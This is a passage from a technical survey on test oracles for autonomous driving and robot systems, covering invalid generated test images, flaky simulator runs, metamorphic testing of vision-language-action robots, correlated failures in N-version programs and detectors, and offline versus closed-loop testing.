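| Generator | Judges agreed on whether it showed a digit | Both saw a digit | Still a 5 (at most) |
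|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore (adapted to test one network) | 68 | 52 | 41 |
| DLFuzz | 73 | 70 | 35 |
| Feature Perturbations | 75 | 61 | 28 |
| Sinvad | 74 | 67 | 6 |
| DeepJanus | 76 | 46 | 4 |

Sinvad's images mostly looked like real house numbers, but they had turned into other digits, so a network that read one of them as a 1 may well have been right. The equivalent for a pedestrian detector would be a test generator that turns a distant pedestrian into a lamp post and then records a miss when the detector reports no pedestrian.

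The house-number images are only 32 pixels wide, and people find many of them difficult to read. But low resolution can't explain the whole problem, because on handwritten digits Sinvad preserved the label in only 58% of its valid images. DLFuzz, which makes very slight changes, preserved it in 99%.

Newer image generators still produce invalid test images. In *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems*, Ghobari, Amini and colleagues (2025) worked with SmartInside AI, a company that looks for defects in photographs of power lines. The company wanted to use its software in Canada, so it had a generative model add rain, fog and snow to 847 photographs from South Korea. Two trained labellers rejected images with distortions or invented objects, and the company's experts then checked whether defects such as a cracked insulator were still present. Of 6,493 altered images, only 54.2% were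 valid.

The labellers had already disagreed on about 13% of the images, and the study left those out. They had written criteria and three hours of training, and their agreement was fairly good, with a kappa of 0.69 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). When Liang and colleagues asked people to rate 118 of *AutoMT*'s generated driving tests for consistency with the originals, 64.5% scored above neutral, but the kappa was only 0.27. Some participants complained that the videos were blurry and unnaturally smooth. Without clear criteria, people may disagree about which tests to throw away.

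### Harmless differences and hopeless situations

A valid altered image can still cause a false alarm if the tolerance is too tight. Suppose light rain makes the braking car's detector find the pedestrian one frame later. The car travels 1.4 m in that time, so it stops 7.8 m short of him instead of 9.2 m. This violates a relation that allows the stopping point to move by at most 1 m, although few people would object to either run.

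Unavoidable crashes are also false alarms, and their share depends on both the system under test and the scenarios. Ghazal and colleagues labelled 40% of the collisions found by their own method as avoidable when they tested the simulator's built-in controller at up to 60 mph, and 84% when they tested TransFuser, a learned controller. A larger share of TransFuser's crashes seems to have happened when it still had room to brake or swerve, although the "avoidable" label is only a rough heuristic.

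### Verdicts that change on repetition

A flaky test sometimes passes and sometimes fails although nothing has changed. In *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023) ran random driving tests ten times each in two common simulators, CARLA and BeamNG. Four of their five set-ups required the car to stay in its lane, keep away from other vehicles, keep away from fixed objects, and reach its destination. The fifth used a single-lane road and checked only lane keeping.

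| Driving system | Simulator | Tests | Tests with mixed verdicts, by requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in controller | CARLA | 1,000 | 4–16% |
| Pylot, which has separate networks for separate tasks | CARLA | 1,000 | 0–6% |
| TransFuser, a single network | CARLA | 100 | 0–40% |
| Built-in driver | BeamNG | 1,000 | 22–74% |
| Built-in driver, single-lane road | BeamNG | 1,000 | 1% |

Other studies report rates within this range. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) found 1% to 5% of its tests flaky and discarded them. *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026) reports that Osikowicz, Shin and McMinn (2025), in *Empirically Evaluating Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems in Simulated Environments*, found about a third of CARLA scenarios potentially flaky. It lists simulator bugs and the rendering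 engine among the causes.

*Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) explains that physics calculations, image rendering and parallel tasks can make repeated simulator runs differ even when a fixed random seed should make them identical.

Treating flaky failures as false alarms is mostly a mistake. Amini and colleagues watched videos of 40 flaky tests. Only one showed a physically impossible event, in which the streets disappeared from under the car. In 11, a vehicle behaved erratically, for example by spinning around. The other 28 showed ordinary variation, such as a car that hit another vehicle in some runs and missed it in others.

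In 66 of 1,000 tests, Pylot violated the requirement to keep away from other vehicles in at least one of ten runs. About 64 of those 66 tests passed in some runs and failed in others, so a tester who discarded flaky tests would have lost nearly every failure. A tester who ran each test only once would have found 19 failures.

This case is like the drone's shadow. A small timing difference inside the simulator isn't a fault in the car, but real cameras and computers have them too. If such differences determine whether the car hits someone, the car was too close to failure in every run.

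### Whether people would agree

Automatic verdicts usually rest on a simple measure, and people may disagree with them. In *How does Simulation-based Testing for Self-driving Cars match Human Perception?*, Birchler, Mohammed and colleagues (2024) compared automatic verdicts with human judgements for lane keeping. Their 50 participants watched simulated drives on a screen and through a virtual-reality headset, then rated each drive from 1 (very unsafe) to 5 (very safe).

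On average, participants rated drives that stayed in the lane as safer than drives that left it, so the automatic verdict broadly matched their impressions. Obstacles made drives that left the lane seem significantly less safe, but had no significant effect on drives that stayed in it. Participants also felt safer when they could control the car's speed.

This last result makes human ratings awkward as a standard. Passengers feel safer on the same kind of drive when they can press a key, but their feelings don't affect whether the car left its lane. The study also compared average ratings, so it doesn't give a false-alarm rate for individual tests. It used only a few roads, which limits how far the result applies.

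Whether an individual verdict is judged correct seems to depend on who checks it. Tian and colleagues checked their own tool, DeepTest, and judged about 2% of its 6,339 reported errors to be false alarms. The licensed drivers who checked *AutoMT* disagreed with about a third of its verdicts. The tools and tests differ, so the gap is only suggestive, but a count of false alarms is more convincing when outsiders do the checking.

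### How the methods compare

Two of the oracles from earlier sections have measured rates for both kinds of error. The table applies the formula above to these two and to the invented oracle from the example.

| Oracle | Failures caught | False alarms | Reports that are real if 0.5% of tests fail | Reports that are real if 20% fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The invented oracle | 90% | 3% | 13% | 88% |
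| Added snow, as a metamorphic relation | 72% | 15% | 2% | 55% |
| GPT-4.1 judging whether a robot put one object on another | 97% | 25% | 2% | 49% |

At the measured rates, both oracles in the last two rows would be nearly useless for finding rare failures unless something else filtered their reports, but either could save a person a good deal of work on a robot that fails one task in five. The rates come from different systems and would change with the tests, so they don't show which method is better.

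When two versions of a detector disagree on a yes-or-no question, one of them must be wrong. The error may not be in the new release, which was wrong in only a quarter of the disagreements in the earlier example. Two versions of a controller can disagree without either being wrong, because different outputs can both be acceptable.

Stated properties probably raise the fewest false alarms when they are simple and a simulator supplies the measurements. If the simulator records that the car touched the pedestrian, people may dispute whether the car could have avoided it, but little else. More elaborate properties raise more false alarms. Of the 158 failures that *MANGO* reported and the end-state oracle did not, 123 were due to errors in the checks or the simulator.

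Metamorphic testing is the most prone to invalid tests because it depends on altering inputs. The tests take little compute to run, but engineers need considerable time to read the reports, and a tool that produces ten times as many tests at the same false-alarm rate also produces ten times as many false reports.

### Filtering out invalid images

Testers can remove many false alarms by checking whether an altered image is valid before they look at the network's answer. Riccio and Tonella tried two automatic validators, which learn what the training images look like and reject images that differ too much. The validators agreed with people on 78% of the images. They tended to reject images that looked unusual but were still readable, such as DeepJanus's black-and-white house numbers. With photographs of everyday objects, they accepted everything, including some images that people found meaningless.

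These validators also check only whether an image is the right kind of input, such as a house number. They therefore accept a clear picture of a 1 even if the test still expects a 5.

Ghobari and colleagues compare each altered image with its original and bring in a person for the doubtful cases:

1. People mark a small part of the images as valid or invalid.
2. A classifier learns from these images, using 13 measures of how similar the original and the altered image are.
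3. It accepts its own verdict on the remaining images where its confidence is high enough.
4. A person checks some of the others, the classifier learns from the answers, and the process repeats until no images are left.

For the power-line images, this reached 96% accuracy with people checking 19.5% of the images, and 99% with people checking 43%. On a public set of small images, where the question was whether a car was still recognisable, people had to check 48.8% and 82.1% to reach the same accuracy. The reduction in manual checking is therefore large for some kinds of image and modest for others.

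Even an imperfect validator can remove most false failures. Suppose 54% of 10,000 altered images are valid, and a network fails on 2% of the valid images and 40% of the invalid ones. This produces about 108 real failures and 1,840 false ones. A validator that discards 5% of the valid images and keeps 5% of the invalid ones leaves about 103 real failures and 92 false ones.

Another approach is to build the check into the generator. Zhang and colleagues require each generated image to satisfy the conditions in which the vehicle is meant to operate. Their snow relation still had the 15% false-alarm rate in the table above, so the requirement alone was evidently not enough to prevent false alarms.

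### Repeating runs and setting tolerances

Running a flaky test repeatedly gives a failure rate, which is more informative than a single verdict. Ten runs are often too few, however. If a car hits the pedestrian in 10% of runs, the chance of seeing no collision in ten runs is $0.9^{10}$, or about 35%.

Repeating tests is also slow. One Pylot test takes 5.6 minutes on average, so running 1,000 tests ten times takes about 39 days on one computer. Amini and colleagues trained classifiers to predict from a single run whether a test is flaky, so that testers can repeat only the suspicious ones. The classifiers scored 82% to 96% in three set-ups, on a measure that accounts for both missed flaky tests and stable tests wrongly flagged as flaky. They did better than a simple comparison of two or more runs.

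Tests need less repetition for some uses, such as training input-based assertions. Jodat and colleagues trained their assertions on the same tests with different, inconsistent verdicts, and the accuracy varied by only about 4% on average. Engineers who can accept that variation don't have to remove flaky tests from the training data.

*Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) describes a different remedy, running the test in more than one simulator and trusting the results more when the simulators agree. This should filter out failures caused by a quirk of one simulator, but it could also filter out a real failure that only one simulator models well enough to reproduce.

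Repeated runs can also supply the tolerance for a relation. For each test, Amini and colleagues measure the spread of the results,

$$\max(f_1, \dots, f_n) - \min(f_1, \dots, f_n),$$

where $f_i$ might be the smallest gap to another vehicle in run $i$. They use this to detect flaky tests, but it also shows how much difference a tester should expect when nothing has changed. If ten runs of the unchanged braking test leave gaps between 8.6 and 9.7 m, a gap of 9.0 m in rain is no evidence that rain matters.

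The range of ten runs is still too narrow to serve as the tolerance by itself. If rain has no effect, the rainy run is equally likely to rank anywhere among the eleven results, so it has a 2/11, or 18%, chance of being the highest or lowest and falling outside the range of the other ten. With $n$ unchanged runs the probability is $2/(n+1)$, so a false-alarm rate of 3% takes about 66 runs. Testers can reduce the number of runs by adding a margin, or by repeating the rainy test too and comparing medians.

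Each test needs its own tolerance. In 12 of the 17 combinations of set-up and requirement, the results of the least stable test spanned the entire range that Amini and colleagues observed. A common tolerance wide enough for that test would accept almost any result in the others. But if the unchanged car sometimes stops and sometimes hits the pedestrian, the tester should investigate the car rather than widen that test's tolerance to include the collision.

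### Checking that the crash was avoidable

After a crash, a solvability check tests whether the car could have avoided it. Nishiyama, Ynocente Castro and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Avoidable Planner Failures of Autonomous Vehicles using Counterfactual Analysis*, built such a check into a search for crashes at simulated junctions, so that the search would find defects in the planning software and not just unavoidable crashes.

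*Automated and Complete Generation of Traffic Scenarios at Road Junctions* counts a collision as avoidable only if the other object was within view of the car's sensors for long enough beforehand. At 13.9 m/s, the car needs 13.8 m to stop, a distance it would cover in about one second without braking. Braking alone therefore can't prevent a collision with a pedestrian who steps out from behind a van half a second beforehand, but it can if the pedestrian has been in view for three seconds.

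The time available to avoid the collision has to be counted from when the sensors could first pick up the pedestrian, whether or not the software recognised him. Otherwise, the tester would overlook crashes caused by poor detection. If the detector took 2.5 of the three seconds to report the pedestrian, a tester who counted from that report would judge the collision unavoidable and discard a real fault.

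## Which faults each method misses

An oracle can also pass a test in which the behaviour was wrong, and these missed faults are harder to notice than false alarms. In the earlier example with 10,000 tests and 50 real failures, the hypothetical oracle fails 344 tests, and engineers look at all of them. Five real failures remain among the 9,656 tests that passed. Engineers have no reason to open a test that passed, and checking all 9,656 at ten minutes each would take about 1,600 hours.

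A pass rules out different faults depending on the method. Suppose the braking car's detector never recognises people in wheelchairs. If a tester darkens a frame, the detector misses the person in both the original and the darkened version, so the metamorphic relation holds. A second detector trained on similar images will probably miss the person too, in which case comparing the two detectors shows no disagreement. The property that a detected object keeps its class doesn't apply, because the detector never found the person. The property that the car stays at least 2 m from the person would expose the fault, but a car that brakes so late and so hard that the car behind runs into it could still satisfy that property.

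To count the faults a method misses, researchers need another way to know the faults exist. They can run a different oracle on the same tests, compare the system with a trusted reference, or insert known faults.

### Two oracles on the same robots

In *Metamorphic Testing of Vision–Language Action–Enabled Robots*, Valle and colleagues judged the same runs with both metamorphic relations and end-state checks. They tested five models (OpenVLA, $\pi_0$, SpatialVLA, GR00T-N1.5 and EO-1) on two simulated robots and four tasks: picking up an object, moving one object near another, putting one object on another, and putting an object in a container.

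Let $\tau(P,E)$ be the path of the robot's gripper for instruction $P$ in environment $E$, with subscripts $s$ and $f$ for the source and follow-up tests. The relations limit the distance $d$ between two paths, which the study measures as the Fréchet distance. Suppose a person walks along one path and a dog along the other, and each can vary its speed but never turns back. Then $d$ is the length of the shortest leash that lets both reach the end.

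| Change to the source test | Relation |
|---|---|
| Replace the verb with a synonym ("grab" for "pick") | $d(\tau(P_s,E),\tau(P_f,E)) \lesssim \delta$ |
| Add an object that the task does not involve | $d(\tau(P,E_s),\tau(P,E_f)) \lesssim \delta$ |
| Change the brightness slightly | $d(\tau(P,E_s),\tau(P,E_f)) \lesssim \delta$ |
| Negate the instruction ("don't pick the apple") | $d(\tau(P_s,E),\tau(P_f,E)) \gtrsim \delta$ |
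| Move the target object by $\Delta p$ | $\alpha\lVert\Delta p\rVert \lesssim d(\tau(P,E_s),\tau(P,E_f)) \lesssim \beta\lVert\Delta p\rVert$ |

With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 2$, for example, moving the apple by 10 cm should change the path by 5 to 20 cm.

The experiment started from 1,864 runs that had passed the end-state check. Applying all five changes to each gave 9,320 pairs of source and follow-up tests. The table shows how many failures each oracle found at three thresholds:

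| Threshold | Only the end-state check | Only a relation | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 m (strict) | 640 | 3,527 | 3,655 |
| 0.2 m (medium) | 1,776 | 1,991 | 2,519 |
| 0.3 m (loose) | 2,877 | 882 | 1,418 |

(The paper prints 882 as "8882", but its total of 5,177 failures shows that this is a misprint.)

At the loose threshold, the relations missed 2,877 of the 4,295 end-state failures, or about two thirds. This is not very surprising, because a pick-up counts as successful only if the robot lifts the object by at least 2 cm, and a gripper that closes just beside the object can follow almost the same path as one that grasps it.

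The end-state check missed other kinds of failure. Two experts watched videos of 192 failures, half detected by each oracle, and described what went wrong. The end-state check mostly found incomplete tasks and steps in the wrong order, while the relations more often found detours, unsteady movements and collisions.

The counts are weaker evidence of how many faults the relations find. Valle and colleagues set the thresholds near the 20th, 50th and 80th percentiles of the measured distances, then adjusted them with experts. By definition, about 80%, 50% and 20% of the distances exceed those percentiles, so the shares of pairs that broke a relation (77%, 48% and 25%) follow largely from the choice of thresholds. A much steadier robot would get similar shares if testers set its thresholds the same way.

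Valle and colleagues also treat violations as only potential faults. Their experts explained why a robot had failed but didn't judge whether it had. Some violations may be sensible behaviour. Adding an object violated its relation more often than the other changes violated theirs in most combinations of model and task, but the object stood only 10 cm from the target, so it may be reasonable for the gripper to go around it.

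The relations also predicted task failure poorly. At the medium threshold, they flagged 59% of the follow-up runs that failed the end-state check and 40% of those that passed it. Part of the mismatch may come from the negated instructions, which make up a fifth of the follow-up tests. Valle and colleagues do not state how the end-state check scored these. If the check still required a lifted apple, it counted a robot that correctly left the apple alone as a failure.

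Every source run in the study had passed the end-state check, so the study can't show how often a metamorphic relation misses a task that the robot fails in both the source and follow-up runs. Using only successful source runs kept earlier failures from inflating the relations' results, but it also excluded the failures that metamorphic testing is least able to detect.

### Programs that fail together

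Comparing versions misses a fault when both give the same wrong answer. Engineers call it a common-mode failure when two versions, or a system and its oracle, go wrong on the same input for the same reason.

Accepting every output on which two versions of a program agree is safe only if the versions rarely make the same mistake. Some engineers argued that testers could do this for a very large number of inputs without working out the right answers. The best-known evidence on whether versions make the same mistakes comes from Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

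Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it. Each version had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, so that testing would not remove the same mistakes from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran each version on a million random inputs and compared its 241 results per input with those of a reference program.

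Individually, the versions were very reliable. Six never failed, and the average failure rate was 0.07%. But more than one version failed in 1,255 tests, about ten times the 127 that Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) calculates for independent failures. In two tests, eight versions failed at once.

One mistake that more than one programmer made was in checking whether three points lie on a straight line. A program can check this from the angle at one of the points, which is 0° or 180° if they do, but these programmers handled only one of the two cases. The mistake made one version, A, fail 231 times and another, B, fail 37 times, with B failing only on inputs where A also failed. A tester who compared A with B would see up to 194 disagreements from this mistake, with A wrong in every one, and would probably never learn that B had the same mistake.

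Different versions of a program can fail on the same input because of different mistakes. Knight and Leveson report in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that many of the faults behind the joint failures seemed unrelated and were sometimes in quite different parts of the programs. Some inputs are harder to handle, and different programmers get them wrong in different ways.

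Critics replied that a stricter development process would have removed most of these faults. Knight and Leveson pointed to a NASA experiment with 20 versions, developed by a method close to the one the critics recommended. Those versions did not fail independently either. Knight and Leveson also stressed that they had rejected only the assumption of independent failures, not the use of several versions. Groups of three versions failed in about 0.004% of their tests, roughly one seventeenth of the rate for single versions. This was a considerable improvement, but the published counts imply that the rate would have been about 0.0001% if the versions had failed independently.

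In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI models in place of the students. They combined five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages to produce 69 programs, of which 48 passed the initial 200 tests. Of those 48, 27 never failed in the million tests that followed. At least two programs failed in 429 of the million tests, compared with 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

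The most common mistake was again geometric. The program had to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many versions calculated the circle that passes through all three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. For the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the circle through all three has a radius of 13, but a circle of radius 5 can contain them. If the given radius is 6, these versions wrongly report that the points don't fit.

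Using different programming languages did not always prevent shared mistakes. Among 146 pairs of faulty versions written in different languages, 81 pairs failed on exactly the same inputs. Comparing the two versions in any of those 81 pairs would probably show no disagreement.

Majority votes among three versions reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131 per million tests, but the worst groups of three still failed 419 times. Newer coding agents probably make fewer mistakes, but that alone would not make the remaining mistakes independent.

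### How correlation hides misses

Suppose two pedestrian detectors each miss $p = 2\%$ of pedestrians. If their misses are independent, both miss the same pedestrian with probability $p^2$, or 0.04%. If their misses have a correlation of $\rho = 0.3$, the probability is

$$p^2 + \rho\,p(1-p) = 0.0004 + 0.3 \times 0.0196 \approx 0.0063.$$

Both detectors now miss 0.63% of pedestrians. Since each misses 2% in total, a comparison cannot reveal nearly a third of either detector's misses.

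In an hour of driving with one pedestrian in each of the 36,000 frames, each of the two detectors misses 720. If their errors are independent, both miss the same pedestrian in about 14 frames. With an error correlation of 0.3, this rises to about 226 frames. Disagreements fall from about 1,411 to 988, so a tester could mistake more similar errors for better detection.

The same numbers show why an oracle's average accuracy can be misleading. Each detector finds 98% of all pedestrians but only 69% of those the other misses, so when one serves as the oracle for the other, it is least reliable in the frames where the other fails.

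To estimate the overlap, a tester can label a random sample of frames on which the detectors agree. A sample of 1,000 such frames would contain six or seven shared misses if the detectors' errors had a correlation of 0.3, and most likely none if the errors were independent. Labelling the sample would take about 23 hours at 82 seconds per pedestrian, the rate of the faster KITTI procedure. This is feasible because the misses in the example are fairly common. For the far lower failure rates required of life-critical software, Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* concludes that experiments cannot justify the assumption that separately written versions fail independently.

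### Detectors that make the same errors

Separately developed detectors often learn from the same public datasets, which can give them another source of shared errors. Li, Sarna and Lin (2025), in *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models*, trained different kinds of model on the same data and measured how strongly their errors correlated. The correlation was high between two convolutional networks (the usual type for images) but weak between these and other kinds of model. The models were small and trained on only 2,000 images, so the exact values probably don't apply to a car's detector.

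Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, ran seven full object detectors on 2,000 images from a simulated drive in CARLA, which supplies the correct bounding boxes. They counted both missed objects and false detections as errors. For each pair of detectors, they calculated two measures from which one can directly derive the share of objects that both get wrong and the share that at least one gets wrong.

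The sum of these two shares equals the sum of the detectors' individual error rates, because it counts each shared error twice. Dividing twice the shared errors by this sum gives the average share of a detector's errors that the other detector also makes:

| Pair | Both wrong | At least one wrong | Share of a detector's errors that the other also makes |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n and YOLOv11n | 14.5% | 23.2% | 77% |
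| YOLOv8n and YOLOv5n | 15.6% | 25.0% | 77% |
| YOLOv8n and FCOS | 7.8% | 27.1% | 45% |
| FCOS and SSD | 7.1% | 32.2% | 36% |

The YOLO detectors belong to one family and share most of their errors. A tester who used YOLOv5n to check YOLOv8n would miss about three-quarters of YOLOv8n's errors. FCOS and SSD have different designs and share the smallest fraction of their errors, but they are still both wrong on the same 7.1% of objects, compared with less than 4% if their errors were independent.

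Adding detectors helps, but with diminishing returns. Five detectors of different designs were all wrong on 4.4% of objects. When Nagao and Machida instead ran one detector on images from five cameras, mounted up to 60 cm to either side of the centre, all five results were wrong on 9.7% of objects. Using different models therefore seems to help more than using slightly different views, although all of this evidence comes from one simulated town.

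### Expected values that move with the fault

Property tests can share errors with the system too, if they take their expected values from it. Canedo (2026), in *Oracles That Cannot Fail*, calls this oracle anchoring and measures its effect with mutation testing. A tool makes many copies of a program, called mutants, each with one small deliberate fault, such as "greater than" in place of "at least". If every test passes on a mutant, the tests have missed its fault.

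Canedo had written 12 suites of property tests for an air traffic control simulator with no learned components. These tests check how aircraft behave over time. In an experiment with 366 mutants in four parts of the simulator, the property tests detected three mutants that the ordinary hand-written tests missed, while the hand-written tests detected 64 that the property tests missed.

One reason was the test for holding patterns. A waiting aircraft flies a racetrack-shaped loop whose width is twice its turning radius. The test required the measured width to be within 6% of the expected width, but it calculated the expected width with the program's own turning-radius function, using the aircraft's actual speed. Some mutants made the aircraft fly at the wrong speed. At 200 knots instead of 230, the loop is 24% too narrow, but the expected width also shrinks by 24%, so the test passes.

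In general, if a fault multiplies both the measured value $m$ and the expected value $e$ by $k$, then

$$\frac{km}{ke} = \frac{m}{e},$$

and the oracle can't notice the change. More tests don't help, because the fault cancels out on every input. The holding suite had passed on every change to the program for a month.

Canedo then calculated the expected width from the published speed for the aircraft's altitude. With this fix and no new assertions, the tests detected 8 more of the 46 mutants in that part of the program. All eight cause the same symptom, a wrong holding speed, and the same three tests caught them all, so the gain is smaller than it sounds.

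The reverse experiment supports the explanation. Canedo took a healthy test of a timer, which detected 18 of 19 mutants, and made it read the program's own timer instead of measuring the time itself. Detection fell to 14. An oracle based on a separate model of the timer detected the same 18 mutants as the original test. A property test can evidently do as well without such a model if its expected values come from outside the code under test.

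Taking a value from the code under test does not always make a test miss faults. Canedo found six cases of this in 3 of the 12 suites, and two of the six cases accounted for 11 of the 12 mutants that the repairs recovered. In the other four, for example, the value only set the aircraft's starting position, or was used in a limit so loose that the value's source hardly mattered.

The mutants also showed where properties were missing. When two aircraft are about to collide, one should climb and the other descend, but no test checked this. Canedo added the check and found a real defect in which the program told both aircraft to climb if both were on final approach. The logs of 147 earlier warnings had shown opposite instructions every time because they recorded what the program first chose, not what it finally sent to the aircraft.

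All of this comes from one program, and one author wrote its code and tests with help from AI models. The cancellation would happen no matter who wrote the test, but other authors might take expected values from the code more often or less often.

### Independence from the system under test

Canedo's cancellation also explains why metamorphic relations miss errors that affect both runs alike. Suppose a sine routine always returns twice the correct value. It still satisfies $\sin(x) = \sin(\pi - x)$ and $\sin(-x) = -\sin(x)$, because the factor of two appears on both sides. But it violates

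$$\sin^2(x) + \sin^2(90^\circ - x) = 1,$$

since the left side becomes 4. The number 1 comes from mathematics and doesn't change with the fault.

The braking car can have a similar fault. Suppose its detector overestimates every distance by 20%. The detector still reports a shorter distance when the pedestrian is closer, so it satisfies a relation that requires this. If a tester also uses the detector to check the 2 m minimum gap, a real gap of 1.7 m appears as 2.04 m and the run passes. If the tester uses the simulator's distance instead, the run fails. A model that judges videos of the car could make a related mistake if it was trained on the same images as the detector.

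Independence also concerns the people who write the tests. Knight and Leveson think people who prepare test data probably make the same mistakes as programmers. Canedo had tried each property test on a hand-picked fault, but this did not reveal the problem because the same person had picked the fault and written the test. Mutants generated by a tool avoid this bias, but they cover only the kinds of fault the tool can make.

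An oracle with different weaknesses can therefore be more useful than a more accurate one that resembles the system. Suppose a laser scanner misses 5% of pedestrians, and its misses are independent of the camera detector's. The scanner then catches 95% of the pedestrians the detector misses. The second camera detector in the earlier example catches only 69% of them, even though it misses only 2% of pedestrians overall. Someone has to review the extra disagreements caused by the scanner's own misses, but this seems worthwhile because the scanner finds so many more faults.

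An update may remove this advantage. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*, report that retraining raised the accuracy of a network that detects cyberattacks from 97.7% to 99%, but the network also began to misclassify 784 test items (out of 170,603) that it had previously classified correctly. They warn that an updated object detector could similarly start to miss obstacles that the laser scanner also misses. They have not observed this in a vehicle, but the possibility is a good reason to measure the overlap again after each retraining.

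## Whether a component's result predicts what the vehicle does

After retraining a detector, engineers usually test it alone on recorded images first. This takes few resources, and any failure can be traced to the detector. Critics argue that only the behaviour of the whole vehicle counts, because a wrong bounding box harms nobody unless the car acts on it. The dispute is over whether a good result on recordings is evidence that the car will drive safely.

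### Five missed frames or twelve

When a pedestrian appears 30 m ahead, the car must start braking within about 1.17 seconds to stop in time. Its camera records ten frames a second. If the detector misses the first five frames, the car starts braking after 0.5 seconds and stops 9.2 m short of the pedestrian. If it misses the first twelve, the car starts braking after 1.2 seconds and hits the pedestrian.

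A detector can have the same average accuracy on two drives that end differently. Suppose it misses 60 of the 36,000 frames in an hour of driving, a miss rate of 0.17%. If the misses come in twelve runs of five frames, each starting just as a pedestrian appears at 30 m, the car stops in time for all twelve pedestrians. If they come in five runs of twelve frames, again starting as a pedestrian appears at 30 m, the car hits all five.

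The pedestrian's distance matters as much as the number of missed frames. If a pedestrian steps out 20 m ahead, the car has only 0.45 seconds to spare, so missing five frames is enough to cause a collision. At 100 m, the car can miss about 60 frames and still avoid one.

A car can also crash when its detector is right in every frame. On a wet road where the car can brake at only 4 m/s², it needs 24 m to stop. If the controller doesn't start braking until the pedestrian is 20 m away, the car hits him at about 5.8 m/s.

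Even on a dry road, a box that counts as correct can cause the controller to brake too late. Suppose the car estimates distance from the height of the box, and the detector draws every box a third too short. The IoU is 0.67, which passes the usual threshold of 0.5, but the car overestimates the distance to a pedestrian by 50%. A controller that brakes at an estimated 20 m starts braking when the pedestrian is 13.3 m away, but the car needs 13.8 m to stop.

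### Steering networks on recordings and on the road

In an offline test, a network processes recorded images and its output has no effect on the next one. In a closed-loop test, its output drives the car. Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2021), in *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?*, compared the two for three networks that steer from camera images. They generated 90 simulated scenarios that covered every pair of settings for 32 attributes, such as road shape and weather, and judged each network in two ways:

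- **Offline**, it passed if its steering angle was within 2.5° of the correct one on average. The simulator calculated the correct angle from the road.
- **In closed loop**, it passed if the car stayed within about 1 m of the centre of its lane.

| Network | Unsafe drives in closed loop (of 90) | Unsafe drives that passed offline | Share missed offline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn | 76 | 40 | 53% |
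| Chauffeur | 72 | 57 | 79% |
| Komanda | 76 | 53 | 70% |

Small errors add up when nothing corrects them. In one drive, the steering error was below 1° in every image, yet the car strayed more than 1.5 m from the centre. The study confirmed with a third network the finding that Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2019) had reported for two networks in *Comparing Offline and Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks*.

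Only two drives failed offline but passed in closed loop, and on both the road was too short for the car to drift far enough to fail. This is weak evidence that a large offline error predicts an unsafe drive, because the networks failed at least 80% of all the scenarios in closed loop, so most offline failures would have matched an unsafe drive by chance.

Ul Haq and colleagues also looked for conditions, such as a type of road, in which testers could rely on the offline result and skip the simulation. No rule predicted with more than 71% accuracy whether the two results would agree.

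In *Model vs system level testing of autonomous driving systems*, Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2023) dispute the main finding. They argue that averaging over a whole drive hides the errors that matter. A network that is wrong by 1° for 57 seconds and by 10° for the last three has an average error of only 1.45°, which passes. They also object that the correct steering angles came from an autopilot following its own path, so they did not fit what the network saw once the car had drifted off that path.

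In Stocco and colleagues' replication, two networks, Autumn and Chauffeur, drove a small radio-controlled car around an 11 m track and a simulated copy of the car around a copy of the track. Each network made 18 normal drives and 18 failed ones in each environment. Fog, blur and other damage to the images caused the failures. Stocco and colleagues scored only the three seconds before the car left the road. They took the correct steering angle from the most similar image in a human driver's recordings.

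With this method, offline scoring missed two of Autumn's 18 failures in each environment and none of Chauffeur's. Averaging over whole simulated drives instead missed 11 of Autumn's failures and 9 of Chauffeur's. On the physical car, this method also raised four false alarms for Autumn and five for Chauffeur. One of Autumn's occurred because the network began to turn a few frames before the human driver did.

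The replication is good evidence that the errors are visible in individual images and that averaging hides them, but much weaker evidence that offline tests can replace driving. The tester knows which three seconds to score only after the car has left the road. With recordings alone, a tester could score every three-second stretch and report the worst, which would probably find more failures but also raise more false alarms. Similarly, a tester could report the longest run of frames missed by the braking car's detector alongside the average.

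Crespo-Rodriguez and colleagues trained classifiers on 6,122 simulated lane-keeping tests and predicted the outcome best when they combined road shape with the car's motion. However, data on the car's motion become available only once the test is running.

### How a few laser points change a predicted path

Between the detector and the brakes there are usually other components, and each can reduce or enlarge an error. Pham, Yang and Yang (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of LiDAR-based 3D Obstacles Detection*, followed errors from the sensor through two of these stages. Their tool, SORBET, makes small changes to laser scans, most of them no larger than the sensor's normal inaccuracy. They applied it to 3,769 KITTI frames, each with at least 100,000 points, and ran five detectors. The table shows the share of detections that changed:

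| Detector | At most two points removed | Points across the scan shifted by less than 2 cm | 60% of each obstacle's points removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointPillar | 0% | 9.6% | 20.8% |
| PointRCNN | 0.1% | 17.5% | 23.5% |
| Voxel RCNN | 0% | 4.9% | 15.0% |
| TED | 0% | 0% | 9.8% |
| Apollo 5.5 | 2.5% | 6.5% | 20.1% |

The last column simulates repainting a white car black, which makes it reflect less light. Voxel RCNN and TED detect only cars, which are easier to find than pedestrians because they are larger.

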